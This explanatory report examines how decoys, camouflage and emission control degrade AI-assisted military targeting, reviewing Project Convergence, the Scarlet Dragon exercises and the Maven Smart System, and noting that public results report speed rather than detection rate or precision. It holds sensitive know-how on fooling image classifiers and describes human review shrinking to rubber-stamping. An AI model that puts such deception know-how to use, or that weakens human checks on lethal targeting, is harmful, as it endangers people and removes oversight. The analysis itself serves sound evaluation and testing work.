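# How opposing forces deceive AI-enabled sensing and targeting in large military exercises

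## How AI-assisted targeting works and where deception enters

Armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search data from drones, satellites and other sensors for likely targets, and to pass those targets to guns, missiles and aircraft. They test this software in large field exercises. In some of these, a trained unit called the opposing force plays the enemy and may hide its vehicles, jam radios and set out decoys as a real enemy would. Any army that plans to rely on the software needs to know how well it works against these tactics, but there is little public evidence. Most published results cover the speed of the process, and few include the share of hidden vehicles the software found or how often it mistook a decoy for a real target.

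### From sensor to weapon

Suppose an enemy crew parks a self-propelled howitzer, an artillery gun on tracks, at the edge of a wood and hangs a net over it. To destroy it, an attacker has to detect, identify and locate it, approve it as a target, assign a weapon, strike, and assess the damage. Soldiers call this sequence the sensor-to-shooter chain, or kill chain. The U.S. Army's targeting manual, *Army Targeting* (2023), has a slightly different list for targets that appear at short notice (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and several of its steps run at the same time. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, has a useful public explainer on the software's share of the work, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which covers the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform.

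Detection starts with a person deciding where to send the drone, because software can only search the footage it is given. A computer-vision model goes through the drone's video and draws a box around anything that resembles the vehicles in its training pictures. Armies use software for this first pass because they collect far more imagery than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. Analysts focus on what the model has boxed, so if it misses a howitzer in a wood, quite possibly nobody will look at that part of the image.

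In the next step, identification, the model labels the box, usually with a confidence score, and an analyst looks at the picture and accepts or rejects the label. Software that works this way is called aided target recognition. Analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, but an analyst with forty boxes to clear in ten minutes will presumably check each one less carefully than an analyst with four.

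To locate the howitzer, the software plots it on a map alongside radar tracks, radio intercepts and other reports, and staff decide whether the position is accurate enough for the weapon they plan to use. A person must then approve the target. The U.S. Army's manual requires confirmation, verification, validation and authorization even for a target that appears late, though there is less time to complete them. The software helps with approval by showing where friendly troops and civilians are. It then ranks the available weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike, and a person picks one and orders the strike. Afterwards, a sensor looks at the spot again, and someone judges from the images whether the howitzer was destroyed, needs to be hit again, or was a decoy.

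### What deception does to the chain

A howitzer's signature is everything about it that a sensor can pick up: its shape, heat, radar return, radio emissions and movement. A deceiver can shrink the real signature or create a false one somewhere else.

A decoy is a false object or signal that imitates a real target in order to cause a false detection. If a decoy such as an inflatable gun works, the detection software draws a box around it, an analyst confirms it as a target, and a commander approves the strike. Camouflage and emission control are meant to make the system miss a real target. Camouflage includes nets, branches, paint and anything else that makes a target harder to detect or identify. Emission control means limiting one's own radio and radar transmissions, or transmitting from somewhere else, so that they do not reveal a position. Dolan (2025), an Army captain who trains intelligence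 staff at Fort Irwin in California, explains in *Like Moths to a False Flame* that a command post can run a cable to antennas more than two miles away, so that an enemy who traces the signal finds the antennas instead of the command post.

Camouflage can help even if it doesn't hide a howitzer completely. If the model detects a vehicle but cannot tell whether it is an artillery gun or a supply truck, targeting stalls at identification, and the crew may drive away before anyone works out what it is.

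Both kinds of error waste the attacker's time and ammunition. A decoy uses up an analyst's attention, a drone's flight time and finally shells. Firing can also give away the guns' position to counter-fire radar, and Dolan recommends planning for that moment. After a missed detection, the drone goes back for another pass, and gunners who know only that something is in the wood may shell all of it. According to a note by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) on the Army's 2019 deception manual, deception can either delay a decision by adding to the decision-maker's uncertainty or produce a confident mistake by removing it. One convincing decoy leads to a confident mistake, while thirty doubtful shapes on a hillside are more likely to cause delay.

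### Why a person and a classifier make different mistakes

An image classifier learns by adjusting many internal values until its labels match those on a set of example pictures. This process doesn't require it to use the same clues a person would.

Researchers have tested whether people and neural networks recognize objects by shape or by surface, using pictures in which the two conflict, such as an airplane with the skin of an elephant. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports that adults go by shape about 96% of the time and standard neural networks 20% to 40% of the time. The networks' preference for surface comes largely from training. When the researchers trained a network on blurred, faded pictures and gradually sharpened them, roughly as an infant's eyesight develops, its shape score rose from 34%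 to 70% and its accuracy did not fall.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the conflict test is unfair. Its pictures spread the false texture across the background as well as the object, and its human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them toward shape. They instead removed one kind of clue at a time. When they smoothed out the texture, an older standard network kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut each picture into a grid of small tiles and shuffled them, which destroys the shape of an object's parts, that network kept only 28%, while people kept 76% and one of the newer networks kept 65%. Models for satellite and aerial imagery relied on texture more than models for ordinary photographs did, so the general finding may not apply to drones.

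The dispute over texture has limited bearing on the howitzer, because in both sets of results ordinary networks depend on small local details more than people do, and a net or a heap of branches breaks up those details. A person can still use the overall outline, or notice that fresh track marks lead into the trees and do not come out. But networks can also pick out camouflaged objects that people overlook, and engineers can compute patterns that confuse a network while looking like ordinary camouflage to a person.

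Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on seven of those kinds, including two howitzers. Its mean average precision, which measures how well it both names and locates vehicles, was 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most, to 54.1. Multispectral covers, which change a vehicle's surface but leave its outline mostly intact, lowered it only to 75.4. That fits Burgert and colleagues' emphasis on shape better than it fits a simple reliance on texture, although the test included only 69 pictures of such covers, on four kinds of vehicle.

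Stein and colleagues also recovered part of the loss with little effort. They used image-editing software to paint artificial branches and nets onto training pictures, which made up a quarter of the training set. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, with no real change on uncovered ones. A net that defeats one version of a detector may therefore be much less effective against the next, and a report that camouflage "beat the AI" means little without some knowledge of the AI's training data. The photographs were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicles were mostly easy to see, and the detector mainly had trouble telling one vehicle from another. The experiment therefore tests identification and provides little evidence about whether a drone at altitude would notice the howitzer in the first place.

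### What a second sensor adds

Cross-cueing means using one sensor's detection to send a second, different sensor to confirm it. The U.S. Army's manual explains why in a passage about hunting individual insurgents: a radio intercept can locate someone and airborne video can follow them, but either may fail to identify them. The same reasoning applies to vehicles and headquarters. Dolan describes the opposing force at Fort Irwin listening for a visiting unit's radios, then sending a drone that stays only long enough to confirm what is there.

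Cross-cueing makes the deceiver's job harder because a fake has to fool two sensors. If the sensors err independently, a decoy that fools each one half the time fools both only a quarter of the time. But requiring both to agree means missing more real targets. If each sensor detects a real howitzer 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. A careful deceiver tries to make the sensors err together. Dolan wants a fake command post to transmit like a real one and to have tents, antennas and a dummy generator warmed by a truck's exhaust, so that the radio sensor and the camera make the same mistake. Emission control can also prevent cross-cueing, because nobody sends the second sensor if the first detects nothing.

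### Detection rate and precision

Two numbers describe how well a system copes with all this. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system finds. Precision is the share of its reported targets that are real. Both depend on ground truth, an independent record of what was actually in the field. For example:

- A valley holds 10 real howitzers and 10 decoys.
- The system reports 12 targets, of which 8 are howitzers and 4 are decoys.
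- Its detection rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its precision is 8 out of 12, or about 67%.

Precision and recall are each easy to improve at the expense of the other. A system that reports every object in the valley will find all ten howitzers, but many of its reports will be false. One that reports only the most obvious gun will have perfect precision but miss the other nine. Precision also depends on the number of decoys on the field, so the same software can score differently in two exercises. Scores also depend on whether someone counts all the software's detections or only the targets left after an analyst reviews them.

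Neither the detection rate nor the precision accounts for speed. If the system delivers the same 12 reports in one minute instead of an hour, it has still missed two howitzers and reported four decoys, and the guns will fire on the decoys sooner. Speed still matters because a howitzer can move, and it is what people tend to report. CSIS writes that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. That is a very high rate, but it cannot be used to calculate a detection rate or precision.

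### Opposing forces and the combat training centers

At the US Army's combat training centers, a visiting brigade, usually a few thousand soldiers, fights a resident opposing force with simulated fire. The Army regulation that governs them, *Combat Training Center Program* (2018), lists three for field maneuvers: the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk in Louisiana, and the Joint Multinational Readiness Center at Hohenfels in Germany. *How the Army's training 'crucible' bases are changing* (White, 2026) adds a newer center for the Pacific, headquartered in Hawaii with a large training area in Alaska. A brigade's turn at a center is called a rotation and includes 14 days of simulated combat.

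The opposing force lives at the center and fights one visiting unit after another, so it knows the ground and gets a great deal of practice. At Fort Irwin, the opposing force is the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, or Blackhorse, which copies Russian and Chinese methods of finding and hitting targets. The opposing force at Hohenfels also plays a near-peer adversary, an enemy of roughly equal strength, according to *Training to Win at the Joint Multinational Readiness Center* (Preston, 2026). The regulation calls for a "freethinking" opposing force "with an equal chance to win." It also allows trainers to adjust that force's capabilities to suit the visiting unit's training goals, so the opposing force has more freedom to choose its tactics than its equipment.

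The opposing force's equipment makes it harder to judge AI by these exercises. Army Times reported in October 2023 that the Army planned to alter Bradley fighting vehicles to resemble enemy armor in appearance and in their heat, electromagnetic and radar signatures. A classifier trained on pictures of real Russian vehicles might fail to recognize such a surrogate target even if the opposing force had done nothing clever to hide it.

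The visiting brigade also hides and deceives, and its need to do so is growing. The commander at Hohenfels told a conference, which White covered in October 2026, that the number of drones in a rotation there had gone from about 400 to almost 2,000. In Dolan's account of Fort Irwin, the visitors should set out decoys to fool the opposing force's radio sensors, drone and human analysts. Dolan doesn't mention the opposing force using recognition software. A report of successful deception at a training center may therefore well involve no AI, and the deceiver may be the visiting brigade.

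### Rotations, experiments, demonstrations and tests

Military events that look alike can have different purposes. A training rotation is meant to prepare a unit for war. Its main product is an after-action review, in which observers compare what the unit did with the Army's standards. *The Exercise-Experiment (E-E)* (Vogt, Huisingh and Zimmerman, 2021), written by one serving and two retired Army officers, contrasts this with an experiment, whose purpose is to learn something about equipment or methods. Experimenters work from a detailed plan for collecting data, try to control the variables, and can accept the unit losing to the enemy if they learn from the loss. Exercise controllers will not normally stop and rerun a fight because a sensor failed, since that would spoil the training.

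Under the Pentagon's official definitions, a demonstration establishes whether a prototype can do what its developers built it to do, while an experiment pushes the prototype to find its limits. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the people who buy the Pentagon's weapons, reproduces these definitions on its reference page *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*. A demonstration can succeed by that definition without anyone trying to deceive the system. Searching for ways to defeat a technology is called red teaming, and a separate organization often does it.

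An operational test determines whether the troops who will use a system can carry out their missions with it. The rules DAU quotes for quickly built prototypes require a test agency to plan the event with representative units, missions and environments, and military operators to run the system with as little contractor help as possible. Army policy also requires representative threats or validated models of them. If the likely enemy uses decoys, testers ought to explain their absence from an operational test, though not from a demonstration.

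The Army often combines these events, and their purposes can conflict. In 2019 it ran the experiment Cyber Blitz 19 as part of Orient Shield 19, a training exercise with Japanese forces. Vogt and colleagues recount that the training unit sometimes did not do what the experimenters expected, so the controllers had to prompt it a second time to get the result they needed to measure.

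## Staged demonstrations: Project Convergence from 2020 to 2022

Project Convergence is a series of events where the US Army connects prototype sensors, software and weapons and tests them together in the desert. Army Futures Command, the headquarters that develops the Army's new equipment, ran the first in 2020 and larger ones in 2021 and 2022. The 2020 event became known for the claim that AI had cut the sensor-to-shooter chain from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Officials and reporters describing the three events gave many figures for speed but no detection rate or precision, and said very little about deception.

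### Yuma Proving Ground, 2020

The first event began on August 11, 2020, at Yuma Proving Ground, a test range in Arizona, and about 500 people took part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Project Convergence* (2022). A spokeswoman told Janes, a defense publisher, beforehand that the Army had planned it around "two-sensors, two-shooters, and two-targets." By September 23, when the Army flew in reporters to watch, it had become a mock land invasion with 34 new technologies, according to Government Executive's *Inside the Army’s Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* (2020). Artillery and drones attacked the enemy's air defenses before ground vehicles moved in.

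The Army split the work among several AI programs. Prometheus searched satellite images and other sensor data for targets. FIRESTORM recommended a weapon for each target that other systems had found, based on the terrain, the distance, the available weapons and the number of other threats. It also kept two weapons from firing at the same target, which operators otherwise settle by phone. Dead Center ran on a Gray Eagle drone, so the drone could identify a target without first sending its video to a command post. The drone also carried Project Maven software, which let the Army compare the two. Ground vehicles and a small drone used aided target recognition to look for trucks and infantry fighting vehicles.

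FIRESTORM relied on the other programs' detections, so it would presumably have picked a weapon for a dummy missile launcher as quickly as for a real one.

C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) gives the clearest account of a single engagement. Satellites in low orbit photographed the battlefield and sent the images to a ground station at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state, where Prometheus combined the data and identified a target. In some engagements, operators then sent a drone to confirm the target, an example of cross-cueing. An Army official said Prometheus's accuracy was still improving. The target's position then appeared on a digital map, and FIRESTORM recommended a prototype long-range cannon. The operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired at the target, 40 kilometers away.

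The chain was not fully automatic. Breaking Defense's *Pushing Data 'From Space To Mud'* (2020) reports that the satellite terminal produced eight-digit map coordinates but the artillery's software required ten, so a soldier had to correct them by hand. C4ISRNET reported that identifying the target and sending the order to fire took less time than the shell's flight, but it did not publish a time for each step.

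### The 20-second claim

General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made an early version of the claim in a webcast before the September demonstration. According to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, he said the Army was having "some success" in getting from satellite to shots fired in less than 20 seconds, where "tens of minutes" had been acceptable against an enemy like Iraq. Officials at Yuma then gave reporters two figures, 20 minutes and 20 seconds.

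Others who described the event gave different times. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* put one satellite-to-howitzer engagement at under a minute. Murray and an officer on the command's staff later wrote of less than 30 seconds (Murray and Hagner (2021), in *Project Convergence*). Lieutenant General James Richardson, Murray's acting successor, used a baseline of 14 minutes at a public event in 2022, transcribed in CSIS's *Project Convergence*. The accounts also start and stop the clock at different points:

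| Account | Old time | New time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | Sensor data collected | Weapon ordered to engage |
| Breaking Defense | Tens of minutes | Under 20 seconds | Satellite or drone detects target | Artillery opens fire |
| Murray and Hagner | 10 to 20 minutes | Under 30 seconds | Target identified | Engagement |
| Stars and Stripes | Not given | Under 1 minute | Satellite spots object | Howitzer fires |
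| Government Executive | 15 minutes | Under 1 minute | Target sensed | Target hit |
| CSIS (Richardson, on 2021) | 14 minutes | "Seconds" | Soldier sees target | Rounds on target |

C4ISRNET's definition is the most exact and fits the 20-second figure best. That figure cannot include the shell's flight in the 40-kilometer engagement, because the shell would have had to average two kilometers a second, about twice the speed at which a howitzer shell leaves the barrel. Officials also told C4ISRNET that the time depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays the data passed through. The Congressional Research Service cautiously wrote that the Army had "supposedly" completed the sequence in 20 seconds.

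Richardson's 14-minute figure came from the National Training Center, where it was the average time between a soldier spotting the opposing force in a valley and rounds landing on it. It includes the shell's flight and comes from units fighting a live, moving enemy, so comparing it with 20 seconds on a test range exaggerates the improvement. Much of the saving is probably still real, because the shell's flight takes only a minute or two.

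The measured time also excludes the wait for a satellite. Gary Lambert, who led the Army's data analysis in 2021, told the CSIS audience that the Army had concentrated on the part of the chain between the satellite and the gun, and had been "kind of forgetting" how hard it is to get a satellite into position and keep it watching. If an enemy moves its launchers between satellite passes, processing the last image in 20 seconds may not help much.

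### Why shots missed

The Army missed two targets in front of its visitors on September 23, and C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020) explains both misses. In the first, a Gray Eagle drone found a target and ordered a second drone to drop a glide bomb, which the Gray Eagle was supposed to guide over the network. The network connection failed and the bomb missed. In the other, a shell from the prototype cannon landed right next to its target but did not explode.

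Neither miss involved an enemy or mistaken identification. However, Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the exercise, told Government Executive that aided target recognition was "brittle" and needed more training data and more work on recognizing targets while moving over rough terrain. The Army had already trained its algorithms on more than 3.5 million images of friendly and opposing vehicles, C4ISRNET reported. Coffman gave no error rate, so it is unclear whether "brittle" meant that the program occasionally mislabeled targets or that it failed whenever its vehicle crossed rough terrain.

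The visitors probably saw the equipment at its best. Murray told Government Executive that the teams had started six weeks earlier with far more technology than they showed and had worked out which items would be ready.

### Targets without an opposing force

The enemy at Yuma in 2020 seems to have consisted of objects on the range, and reporters named no unit that played the enemy. Fox News' *New Army accelerated multi-node attack enabled by AI at Project Convergence 2020* lists SA-22 air defense systems and T-72 tanks among the targets but does not specify whether they were real vehicles or surrogates. C4ISRNET reported that screens at the demonstration showed live video of "the targets set to be destroyed," so planners had evidently chosen at least those targets in advance.

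The eyewitness reports from Government Executive and C4ISRNET, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield*, do not mention decoys or camouflaged targets, though the Army may have used them. Breaking Defense wrote that Prometheus finds "even camouflaged and hidden" targets faster than human analysts, but gave no test result to support this.

Major General Peter Gallagher, who ran the Army's network modernization, said the 2020 scenario did not include network jamming because the Army was often putting the technologies together for the first time. Another official said there had been some testing without GPS. Breaking Defense's *Network, GPS Will Be Jammed In Project Convergence 2021* (2020) reports both statements.

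### The case for testing connections first

The Army had practical reasons to leave out an active enemy at first. Gallagher said in Breaking Defense's *‘Improvised Mode’* (2020) that many of the devices had probably never been connected to anything outside their own laboratories until June 2020. The radios were meant to link ground troops within a brigade, but the Army was now using them to carry satellite targeting data and communicate with experimental drones. Engineers rewrote code throughout the event, and sometimes a fix for one team's problem created another across the network. If the Army had jammed a network that was already failing on its own, the engineers would have struggled to tell which failures the jamming caused.

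Murray and Hagner also point to the Army's mistakes in its earlier Network Integration Evaluations, when it fixed the requirements for each new system before finding out whether the systems worked together. Several high-profile programs then turned out not to fit with the others. Murray and Hagner wanted to discover such problems while designs were still easy to change. They similarly argue that how much control people should keep over AI is an important question, but that the Army first has to prove it can build the decision loop.

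Thomas Spoehr, a retired lieutenant general then at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agreed that an experiment should have few variables. But Spoehr (2020) warned in *Project Convergence* that as experiments attract more money and attention, they tend to become demonstrations with results settled in advance to avoid embarrassment.

The Army's argument is convincing for jamming but weaker for decoys. A few inflatable launchers among the targets would not have disturbed the network, and they would have given a first estimate of how often Prometheus mistook a decoy for a real target. The best counterargument is that Prometheus was still too immature for this error rate to mean much, but its developers could have compared it with the error rates of later versions.

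### Jamming and robots in 2021

The 2021 event brought in all the military services and ran through October and early November. *Army assesses wins, challenges as PC21 experimentation comes to a close* (Thompson, 2021) reports roughly 1,500 participants at Yuma and at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Congressional Research Service counts about 7,000 people at a number of installations, presumably using a broader definition. The Army tested 110 technologies and 27 links between sensors and weapons, up from six links in 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *At Project Convergence, Army ‘struggling’ to see joint battlefield* (2021). The Army held no live demonstration on its media day, so reporters could not watch for misses as they had in 2020.

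In 2021 the Army disrupted its own communications. It ran each of seven scenarios for about a week and made conditions harder on the Friday. Richardson called this approach "crawl-walk-run" at the CSIS event. Colonel Toby Magsig, who directed the exercise, said the disruptions covered GPS, satellite links and line-of-sight radio, and that equipment could switch to satellites in another orbit when it lost one link. He did not say how the Army cut the links, or how long the targeting chain took with them cut. Richardson conceded that "we could do more," and joked that on some Mondays the Army had degraded the network by itself. On some days, units' automatic reports of their own positions used 96% of the bandwidth.

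Losing a radio link delays or blocks a target report, but it does not test whether the report was correct. The closest thing to a public result on accuracy concerns ground robots that the Army sent to search an area for listed types of target. They drove off-road, shared what they detected and used recognition algorithms to identify the enemy. Lambert said that the robots sometimes misclassified targets, and that soldiers on the range then rewrote the algorithms between runs. Lambert did not say how often the robots made these errors, or whether terrain, distance or concealment caused them. A total error count would be hard to interpret anyway, because the software kept changing.

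Two other problems produced false targets without any enemy action. The services had no shared message format for reporting that a target was already destroyed, so an algorithm might keep directing fire at a wreck. Magsig's team proposed a new format to prevent this. The team also struggled to merge the services' maps, and a green box on the Navy's display could turn red when transferred to the Army's.

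Project Convergence 2021 probably had no live opposing force. Breaking Defense reported in October 2020 that there would be none because the Army intended to fire live ammunition and could not put people in the target area. Spoehr wrote the following month that the Army had promised one, but the Breaking Defense report is more persuasive because it gives a reason. Accounts of the event by Thompson and Breaking Defense mention no opposing force, decoys or camouflage, and do not describe how the Army laid out the targets.

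### Fort Irwin and the Pacific, 2022

British and Australian forces joined Project Convergence in 2022. The event started in September with a mock Pacific campaign centered on Camp Pendleton, on the California coast, and moved in October to a European scenario centered on Fort Irwin. There, a "Red Team" served as a general proxy for Russian forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Convergence* (2022).

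Some soldiers faced a live enemy. *'First Team' participates in Project Convergence 2022* (Daniel, 2022) describes a squadron of the 1st Cavalry Division that moved into attack positions each morning and fought "the opposing forces," with new technology added each day. In one case, a small Raven drone spotted the enemy and a Bradley commander called in the coordinates. The article does not mention recognition software in that detection, and it does not say which unit played the enemy or how freely that unit could act.

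According to Thompson (2022), in *11th ACR's mastery of maneuver warfare informs future prototype development*, selected soldiers from the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, Fort Irwin's resident opposing force, spent seven days playing future American troops. They tried out night-vision and augmented-reality goggles and a device called the ExoBoot. Other members of the regiment may have played the enemy, as the regiment usually does at Fort Irwin, but Thompson does not say so.

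FIRESTORM returned in 2022 alongside SHOT, another program that helps select targets and match them to weapons. FIRESTORM could not fully communicate with Air Force planes, so it did not count A-10 attack aircraft as valid weapons for some targets that tanks could see. Commanders also lost time making sure that shells and aircraft would not collide with the many drones in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine questioned the use of finding targets faster if clearing the airspace then took hours. Air Force systems could send fire requests directly to Army systems, but got no confirmation that the requests had arrived or when anyone would act on them, so staff fell back on a secure chat. The 20-second figure from 2020 does not include delays like these.

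Deception is as hard to trace in 2022 as in the earlier years. Neither Daniel nor Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions decoys, camouflage or jamming by the Red Team, or says whether planners fixed its positions beforehand. According to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence 2022*, the British Army brought electronic warfare and signals intelligence equipment, but the U.S. Army presented its participation as a test of how well allied systems worked together.

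More detailed results may exist that are not public. Magsig said in 2022 that the Army had shared its findings from the previous year with commanders at the secret and top secret levels. But lessons from such events are not always shared well, even within the Pentagon. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Defense Department create a way to consolidate and share what it learns from joint command-and-control experiments (GAO).

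## Scarlet Dragon: live-fire exercises that developed the Maven targeting software

Scarlet Dragon is a series of exercises that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has run since 2020 to develop the Maven Smart System and practice using it. The corps, headquartered at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, commands four divisions and sends troops abroad at short notice. It held an exercise roughly every three months, far more often than the Army held Project Convergence, and relied mostly on units and equipment the services already had. MeriTalk (2024) reported that Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, called the early events "a pickup game." All US combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that direct American operations, now use Maven, and US forces have used it in the 2026 war with Iran.

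### The inflatable tank

The series began as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. The first live-fire event followed in December 2020. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that soldiers and Marines ran an algorithm on commercial satellite images, and it identified an inflatable tank in the open at Fort Bragg. The system passed the data to a Marine missile system, which struck the tank.

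Armies also use inflatable tanks as decoys. The corps wanted the algorithm to classify this one as a tank, so it counted the detection as a success. In a war, the same detection would have been a false positive, and the Marines would have fired a missile at a decoy. The event therefore tested whether the software could find a tank-shaped object in a satellite image and whether the corps could get the object's position to a launcher. It could not test whether the software can distinguish a real tank from a fake.

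The corps had sensible reasons to choose an inflatable. It was cheap and expendable, and the first trial of a new data link needs only something to aim at. But for the cost of some fuel, the corps could also have parked a real tank a few hundred meters away, run the algorithm on both and fired only at the inflatable. If the algorithm had been equally confident about the two, that would have been evidence that a decoy could fool it.

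Mock-ups could also weaken later versions of the software, because the corps has software companies adjust their algorithms after each exercise. If the companies trained on pictures of practice targets labeled as tanks, they would have made the software more likely to mistake mock-ups for tanks. Public accounts of the series do not describe how such pictures were labeled, so this is only a possibility, but testers should check for it.

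### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System grew out of it, and people often use "Maven" for both. CSIS separates the recognition models, which find and label objects in images, from the platform that displays their detections on a map alongside other intelligence. Palantir, a data-analysis company, is the platform's main builder, while other companies have supplied models. The models and the platform can improve separately, so Palantir can remove steps between a detection and an order to fire without changing how well a model distinguishes a tank from a truck.

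*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the version of Maven that the corps used in Scarlet Dragon. Before Maven, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite images. Maven lets them call up the images, choose which recognition algorithm to run on them, and send a strike request up the chain of command for approval. After a strike, analysts record the damage in the same system.

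Maven can also use many other kinds of data. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, CSIS reports. That should help with cross-cueing. After watching the exercise in early 2023, General Andrew Poppas, then head of Army Forces Command, praised the use of several kinds of intelligence to refine a target, according to DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023). He did not mention how often a second source contradicted the first.

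Human oversight of the software seems to have decreased over time. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, author of the 2026 book *Project Maven*, says Maven's developers had counted six points in the decision process where a person took part. According to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, software was replacing the person at three of these points and leaving a supervisor at a fourth. Commanders still made the final decision to strike, but one officer described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept," a remark quoted in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book (Kraus, 2026).

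### Development in 90-day cycles

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched a development exercise in June 2023. In each cycle of about 90 days, the corps set goals, companies changed the software to meet them, soldiers used the new version in an exercise, and their complaints went into the next cycle. The exercises started with basic simulations and worked up to units firing live rounds at practice targets.

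At least 21 software companies took part over the years. The program sometimes gave the same task to two or more of them and compared the results. It both added and dropped companies. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted what annoyed them. A separate contractor, MORSE Corporation, handled continuous testing.

During one of these cycles, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they thought it could do better, so they went to the developers, who quickly revised it to handle a wider range of weather. Probasco does not say what kind of weather it was or how much performance fell. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling.

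This is encouraging because it shows soldiers judging the software themselves and getting it fixed. But deception is much harder to notice than weather. Everyone can see rain, and on a practice range the staff can usually find out what the software should have detected. If an enemy hides six howitzers under nets, the screen shows fewer boxes, as it would if the howitzers had never been there. A good decoy produces the same kind of box and label as a real target. Soldiers would probably discover the mistake only when they examined the damage after a strike, and perhaps not even then. The corps could therefore go through many cycles without correcting a weakness to decoys, because no exercise had exposed it.

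Frequent software updates are an advantage once someone discovers a trick. Stein and colleagues added artificial camouflage to their training images, and a corps with engineers on hand could do the same within weeks.

Cogbill told a conference in August 2024 that the corps tested the algorithms every 90 days and had "another baseline to measure to" each time, MeriTalk reported. The corps therefore seems to have a record of the algorithms' performance going back to 2020. The figures it has publicized are mostly about speed and scale. This may be partly because General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the series began, judged the project's progress by how efficient targeting had become, according to Probasco.

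### What the headline figures measure

Cogbill said that the first "digital target pass," with the inflatable tank, took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours, and that by 2024 the corps could do it in under a minute. Neither Army Times nor MeriTalk specifies when the timing started and stopped. The term "target pass" suggests that the figures measure how long it took to send a target's details from the people who found it to the people who would fire.

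Three months before the first event, officials at Project Convergence claimed that a similar task took 20 seconds with prototype equipment. Ordinary military networks and manual steps therefore probably accounted for more of the 743 minutes than the algorithm did. The improvement also seems to have come fairly late. C4ISRNET reported that in October 2021 Colonel Melissa Solsbury, the corps's chief data officer, said the time from sensor to shooter had fallen by nearly 50% since the first event. If Solsbury was counting from 743 minutes, the process still took about six hours. Officials would not disclose the actual time.

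In the fourth Scarlet Dragon exercise, in October 2021, the software searched satellite images covering a total of 7,200 square kilometers, from Virginia to Georgia, for specific simulated targets. The corps planned to finish by dropping two guided bombs on range targets, but bad weather prevented it. The Navy's part of the exercise let the corps try its algorithms on radar images, which are useful when clouds block ordinary cameras.

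The area measures how much imagery the software can process, but C4ISRNET did not report the software's detection rate or precision. In a search this large, even one false detection per 10 square kilometers would produce 720 false targets, and an analyst who spent a minute on each would need 12 hours to clear them.

C4ISRNET also reported that the process narrowed the search to a box of 10 square feet, roughly one square meter. This figure measures how precisely the corps could locate a target for the bombs. The corps could locate an inflatable tank just as precisely, so the figure doesn't show whether a target is real.

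Probasco reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS calls this comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's effect on productivity.

The comparison is about labor, and even that is hard to interpret. Probasco does not define the performance that the corps matched, though Army Times took it to mean the same workload. The 2003 cell was fighting an enemy that could move and hide, while the corps was running an exercise. It is also unclear whether the 20 people include the company engineers who sat with the soldiers, or whether the 2,000 include people whose work satellite companies and software firms now do. A large saving in labor is still very plausible, because much of the old work was copying information between systems.

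Army leaders want to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be enough to reject an obvious error, but it leaves little time to send a drone for a second look. The public accounts don't include the number of dismissals, which would be useful because a cell that is coping with decoys ought to be rejecting many targets.

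### Published accuracy

Most of the public evidence on Maven's accuracy comes from Bloomberg's reporting and Manson's book. In 2024, Bloomberg reported the best-known figures, from tests that compared the software with the corps's own analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60% of the time. It also reports that Maven's training data emphasized deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere.

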